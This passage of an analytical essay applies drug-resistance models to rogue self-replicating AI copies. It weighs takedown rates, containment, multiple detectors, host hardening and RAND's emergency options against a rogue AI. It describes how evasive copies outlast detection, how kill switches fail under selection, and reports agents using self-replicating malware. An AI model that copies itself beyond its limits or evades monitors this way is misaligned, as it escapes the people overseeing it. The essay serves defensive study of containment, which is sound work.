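Medical researchers have studied the same trade-off in drug resistance. Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, described the two opposing forces, and Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, put them into a formula. The chance that resistance emerges is about 1 − exp(−H), where

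H = ∫ λπ dt − n ln(1 − π₀)

The integral covers resistant strains that arise during treatment. λ is the rate at which they appear, and π is the chance that a new one avoids dying out while it is still rare. The other term covers the n resistant microbes present at the start, each with a survival chance of π₀. A higher dose usually lowers λ, because fewer microbes remain to mutate. But it raises π, because the survivors have less competition.

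Suppose 1,000 detectable copies of a replicator are running and free hosts are plentiful. As before, each copy makes 0.35 copies a day and turnover is 0.05 per day. Suppose also that one new copy in 10,000 is a viable evader, another invented number. If defenders remove copies at a rate of 1.0 per copy per day, the population shrinks at a rate of 0.70 per day. It makes 0.35 × 1,000 / 0.70 = 500 more copies before dying out, so the expected number of new evaders is 0.05. If defenders instead hold the population at 1,000 for 100 days, it makes 35,000 copies and an expected 3.5 evaders.

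Even a viable evader may disappear before it copies itself. With an evasion cost of 0.2 and an evasion benefit of 0.8, the chance that it founds a lasting lineage is one minus the ratio of its loss rate to its copying rate.

| Takedown rate | Detectable copies | Further copies made | Expected evaders | Chance that each founds a lasting lineage | Expected lasting lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
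| 0.30 per day, for 100 days | Stay at 1,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 | 61% | 2.1 |
| 0.35 per day | Halve every 14 days | 7,000 | 0.7 | 57% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 per day | Halve every 3.5 days | 1,750 | 0.175 | 46% | 0.08 |
| 1.0 per day | Halve every day | 500 | 0.05 | 11% | 0.005 |

Heavy takedown lowers each evader's chance of survival here because defenders still find some evaders. If hiding were perfect, that chance would be 82% at every takedown rate, but the heaviest takedown would still produce only one-seventieth as many evaders as takedown that holds the population steady.

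Leaving detectable copies running so that they compete with evasive ones gains almost nothing. If there are a million usable hosts, 1,000 detectable copies slow an evader's copying by 0.1%. Competition can't contain evaders until hosts are scarce.

The last column assumes that defenders keep searching just as hard after the visible copies are gone, and that effort may be hard to justify to whoever funds it. The calculation also assumes that the number of new evaders is proportional to the amount of copying. If people design evaders, removing copies does less to prevent new ones. Emotet's operators, for example, rebuilt their botnet after its takedown.

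Delay is harmful for the same reason. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a RAND exercise in which the role of AI agents in an attack becomes clear only about a week later. In the example, a detectable population grows eightfold in a week if nobody removes it. It may also keep growing after its original source is removed. *EVOMAL* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents that save reusable skills in a shared library, where an attacker had placed an infected skill. When the agents ran on the model Qwen3, the infection rate rose to 68% even though the researchers withdrew the attacker's skill after the first round. By then the agents were writing infected skills themselves.

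### Moderate takedown can be the worst choice

Day and Read found that resistance is most likely to emerge at intermediate doses. Very low doses leave the resistant strain's competitors in place, and very high doses kill even the resistant strain. They call this hump-shaped relationship arguably the most robust finding in the experimental literature. It implies that the best dose is either the smallest that works or the largest the patient can tolerate.

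They simulated two infections that differed only in how much of the drug the resistant strain could withstand, with 5,000 runs at each dose. The largest tolerable dose was best in the first infection, where it also suppressed the resistant strain. In the second, it barely affected the resistant strain, and the smallest effective dose was better. High doses in the second infection led to fewer outbreaks of resistance, but those that occurred were very large. They give HIV as an example of a disease where aggressive treatment works, because a combination of drugs, taken reliably, can stop the virus from replicating at all.

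In the two-variant model, an evader's chance of establishing itself also rises and then falls as the takedown rate increases. Suppose detectable copies have settled at whatever number the takedown rate allows, and one evader appears. Below the break-even rate of 0.017 per day, it can't establish itself. Its chance of founding a lasting lineage is 33% at a takedown rate of 0.07, 61% at 0.30 and 11% at 1.0. Above 1.15, the chance is zero. The chance peaks at the lowest takedown rate that eliminates the detectable variant, because the evader then has all the hosts to itself and faces no more searching than that elimination requires.

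The low end of the range is much less attractive against replicators than against infections. In Day and Read's simulations, the patient's immune system can clear the infection, so a light dose only has to keep the patient well until then. Nothing comparable would eliminate a population of rogue copies. At a takedown rate just below break-even, they would occupy 81% of usable hosts indefinitely.

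### When containment beats elimination

Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, worked out when doctors should contain an infection that they can't cure. In their model, competition from drug-sensitive microbes outweighs the supply of new resistant ones only when the resistant population exceeds a certain size, the balance threshold. In the terms of the two-variant model, it is

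εK(1 − P/K) / (1 − c)

where ε is the share of new copies that are evaders, K is the number of usable hosts and P is the total number of copies that defenders tolerate. With a million hosts, 1,000 tolerated copies and the numbers above, the threshold is about 125 evasive copies. Below it, leaving detectable copies alone speeds up the growth of the evasive population. Above it, they slow it down.

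Both effects are small because there are so few detectable copies. At the threshold of 125 evasive copies, competition prevents one new evasive copy about every 29 days and the detectable copies produce one just as often, while the evasive population grows by about 21 copies a day. If defenders tolerated 800,000 copies, the threshold would fall to 25 and competition would cut the evaders' copying by 80%, so containment would have a large effect.

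Hansen and colleagues' estimates of the benefit of containment also depend on tolerating a high burden. Containment can delay treatment failure more than 2.5 times as long as aggressive treatment if the acceptable burden is 80% of the level at which resistant microbes would stop growing on their own. For perfectly hidden copies in the example, that means accepting rogue copies on about two-thirds of all usable hosts. They note that no burden is acceptable for some infections, such as bacterial meningitis. The same may be true of AI systems that do serious damage.

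They also found that a cost of resistance doesn't necessarily favour containment. A cost that makes resistant microbes more sensitive to competition lowers the balance threshold, so containment is better in more cases. A cost that slows their replication everywhere raises the threshold, because there is less replication for competitors to prevent. In the example, increasing the evasion cost from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 125 to 200. A high cost still helps defenders because evaders spread more slowly, but it helps under aggressive takedown as well as containment.

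If the resistant population starts far below the threshold, containment can fail sooner than aggressive treatment, even when aggressive treatment is also bound to fail. So even if defenders can't win by removing copies, it doesn't follow that they should stop.

### The case for leaving detectable copies alone

The proposal to tolerate detectable copies is strongest when evasive copies are already established and defenders can't clear them. Suppose hosts are full, evasive copies are far more dangerous than detectable ones, and defenders can manage a takedown rate of at most 0.5 per day. Using all of that capacity would leave evasive copies on 46% of hosts. Keeping the rate below break-even would let detectable copies displace them, though this could take years.

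One problem with tolerance is that detectable copies would keep producing new evaders. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows that unauthorised copies can keep accumulating even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, as long as an authorised population keeps producing more. Detectable copies could replenish evasive ones in the same way. With a million hosts and no takedown, they would sustain about 430 evasive copies at any time. A takedown rate of 0.01 per day, still below break-even, would raise that to about 1,240. Tolerance would therefore keep evaders rare but not eliminate them, and any of them might find a way to hide that reduces its replication less.

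Detectable copies could also learn from the evaders around them. In the model, one detectable copy among many evaders reduces their copying by up to r(1 − c), or 0.28 copies a day. If it would adopt their way of hiding within about three and a half days on average, it adds more to the hidden population than it prevents, so tolerating it makes no sense, however many evaders there are. That seems quite a long time for AI agents that can message one another. Bacteria also swap genes, which Hansen and colleagues say makes their analysis much more complicated.

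Defenders also wouldn't know whether they were above the balance threshold. Hansen and colleagues point out that doctors often can't detect resistant cells when they have to choose a treatment. The prostate cancer trial relied on a blood test, and the nearest equivalent for replicators would be a thorough inspection of randomly chosen machines. If inspectors checked 1,000 of a million hosts and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that there were fewer than about 3,000 hidden copies. To rule out more than 125, they would have to check about 24,000 hosts without missing a copy on any of them.

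The copies might also help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model AI agents that work together to break into new machines, so larger groups succeed more often. This creates a critical population size, below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. In one example, the critical size is about 463, so a group of 16 declines. By their formula, if defenders increased the share of agents lost per attempt by half, the critical size would rise to about 21,000.

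That is a strong argument for reducing a population quickly, since a small enough one would collapse without further effort. Crawley and Tanaka present it as a toy model, and it leaves out any shortage of hosts, which is what would make tolerance useful. But if detectable and hidden copies cooperated, tolerating the detectable ones could push the combined group over the threshold.

This would also be hard to carry out, because a doctor decides on one treatment for one patient, whereas the hosts belong to thousands of organisations and households. Each has good reason to delete any copy it finds, and few would keep one for the sake of everyone else's security.

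### Counting damage instead of copies

Defenders presumably care more about damage than about the number of copies. A rough measure of damage is the number of copies multiplied by how active each one is. In the uncrowded example, holding the population at 1,000 copies for 100 days allows 100,000 copy-days of activity, while removing copies at a rate of 1.0 per day allows about 1,400.

When hosts are full, a takedown rate just below break-even leads to less damage than a higher rate only if evasive copies are more harmful than detectable ones. On a million hosts, a rate of 0.5 per day leaves about 464,000 evasive copies, while a rate just below break-even leaves about 810,000 detectable ones. Each evasive copy would therefore have to do at least 1.7 times as much damage as a detectable one for the lower rate to be better. A copy that hides by doing less would probably do less damage. If evasive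 copies were a tenth as active, together they would do about as much damage as 46,000 detectable copies.

Takedown could thus reduce damage while making the population stealthier. It would have a similar effect if defenders removed the most harmful copies first, as they do in the Rogue Replication Timeline, an unofficial offshoot of the scenario *AI 2027*. Selection would then favour copies that do little harm, or little that anyone notices.

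The danger is that quiet copies may become active. If all 464,000 became fully active on the same day, daily damage would rise tenfold. If this happened after 100 days, the outbreak would have to last about six months before its extra damage matched what the tolerated population would have done during those 100 days. That calculation assumes damage is proportional to activity. But many copies acting together could do harm that no number of separate attacks would, and then even a short outbreak could be worse. However, copies that suddenly became active would be much easier to find.

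### Making evasion less worthwhile

Defenders have better options than choosing between heavy and light takedown, because they can also change the cost and benefit of hiding.

One strategy is to use several independent detectors. Suppose four different signs each account for a quarter of takedowns, and hiding from any one of them prevents 80% of the takedowns that rely on it but slows copying by a fifth. A variant that hides from one sign avoids only 20% of all takedowns, which at best offsets its slower copying. A variant that hides from all four avoids 80%, but its copying rate falls by 59%. The lowest break-even rate in a crowded population then rises from 0.017 to 0.14 per day, and the takedown rate needed to eliminate the variant falls from 1.15 to 0.47.

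Running several detectors on the same machine resembles combination therapy for HIV. If one copy in 10,000 escapes each of two detectors by chance, and the chances are independent, one in 100 million escapes both. But copies could acquire the changes they need to evade the detectors one at a time, on machines that run only one of them. The advantage also disappears if a single change defeats all the detectors, or if a copy can work out what the detectors look for.

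Defenders can also change detectors before an evasive lineage has spread. Health authorities in Sweden and Eritrea changed theirs only afterwards. At a takedown rate of 0.30 and with plentiful hosts, a new evasive lineage grows about threefold in a week and 160-fold in a month, so a monthly change could come too late. Switching can also backfire, as in a mathematical example from Cadotte where either of two controls alone would wipe out a population but alternating between them makes it grow. Suppose that under the first detector, each copy of type X leaves two copies of type Y and type Y leaves none, and that under the second the roles are reversed. If the switches come at the right times, the population doubles every generation. Adding a new detector while keeping the old one would avoid this problem.

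Closing hosts to every variant is probably the most dependable option, because it works without finding any copies. Evasion doesn't protect copies against this measure, but it still slows their copying. If copies look for hosts at random, repairing half of the vulnerable machines halves the copying rate, and the takedown rate needed to eliminate the evasive variant falls from 1.15 to 0.45 per day. Without any takedowns, eliminating the evasive variant would require repairing 82% of the machines, and eliminating the detectable variant would require repairing 86%. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a related argument for defences that stop an AI system when it tries to do harm. They would work whether the system was acting on its own or for a criminal, a company or a hostile state.

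Wiping machines on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects them, also affects both variants and raises the break-even rate by raising turnover. But the machines would need a clean source to restore from. In the *EVOMAL* experiment, replacing the skill library's contents faster could turn a dying infection into a self-sustaining one, because infected agents wrote some of the replacements.

Finally, defenders can make evasion harder by looking for things that a copy can't easily do without. A copy can easily disguise itself from a scanner that recognises a program's appearance. If the disguise slowed copying by 2% and prevented 80% of takedowns, the break-even rate would be 0.0013 per day. If defenders instead looked for attempts to spread, and a copy could prevent 80% of takedowns only by halving its attempts, the rate would be 0.083 per day. Identity checks on people who rent computing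 power are a less certain way to make evasion harder. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, these checks hinder rogue AIs, but many get round them through hacking, bribery or false identities. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of how well such checks would work. The checks would make evasion relatively less attractive only if they hindered hidden copies more than visible ones.

### RAND's proposals for an extreme case

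All of these measures take time to prepare. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. It concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing the situation.

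The first two options don't depend on finding individual copies, so they wouldn't favour copies that are good at evading detection. But they are extremely destructive. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield some of the electronics inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

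An internet shutdown would slow the rogue AI's spread but not remove it. One method of shutdown is to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. American organisations run nine of the 12 sets of root servers. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even if a shutdown stopped all copying, a million copies disappearing at 5% a day would take about nine months to die out.

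Vermeer considers the AI tools relatively more promising, though highly speculative. A "hunter/killer AI" would enter infected machines and delete the rogue copies. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. If searching machines from the inside halved the evasion benefit to 0.4, the takedown rate needed to eliminate evaders would fall from 1.15 to 0.38 per day. However, a tool independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might also be hard to control.

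The other tool, "digital vermin", comes closest to using competition against the rogue AI. The vermin would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer credits the idea to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. The vermin would have to break into machines and modify themselves to keep up with the rogue AI, and ideally they would include a kill switch.

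In the two-variant model, the vermin would need to occupy a very large share of the hosts to eliminate the rogue AI. At a takedown rate of 0.07 per day, the detectable variant would die out once the vermin held about 66% of hosts, but the evasive variant would survive until they held about 77%. A release that reached a level between those two shares would therefore eliminate only the detectable variant. Repairing a host would keep the rogue AI off it just as well, without leaving the host running useless calculations.

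The vermin would also replicate, and the rogue AI and the machines' owners would both delete the ones they found, so selection could make them stealthier too. The kill switch is especially vulnerable to selection because using it would spare only the copies in which it no longer worked. If it failed in one copy in 100,000, about ten out of a million vermin would survive and could spread again across the machines the others had just vacated. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover it and use it against the vermin. Some evidence suggests that fights between AI agents can escalate in this direction. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'*, reports that the rival agents in Anthropic's tests went as far as using self-replicating malware.
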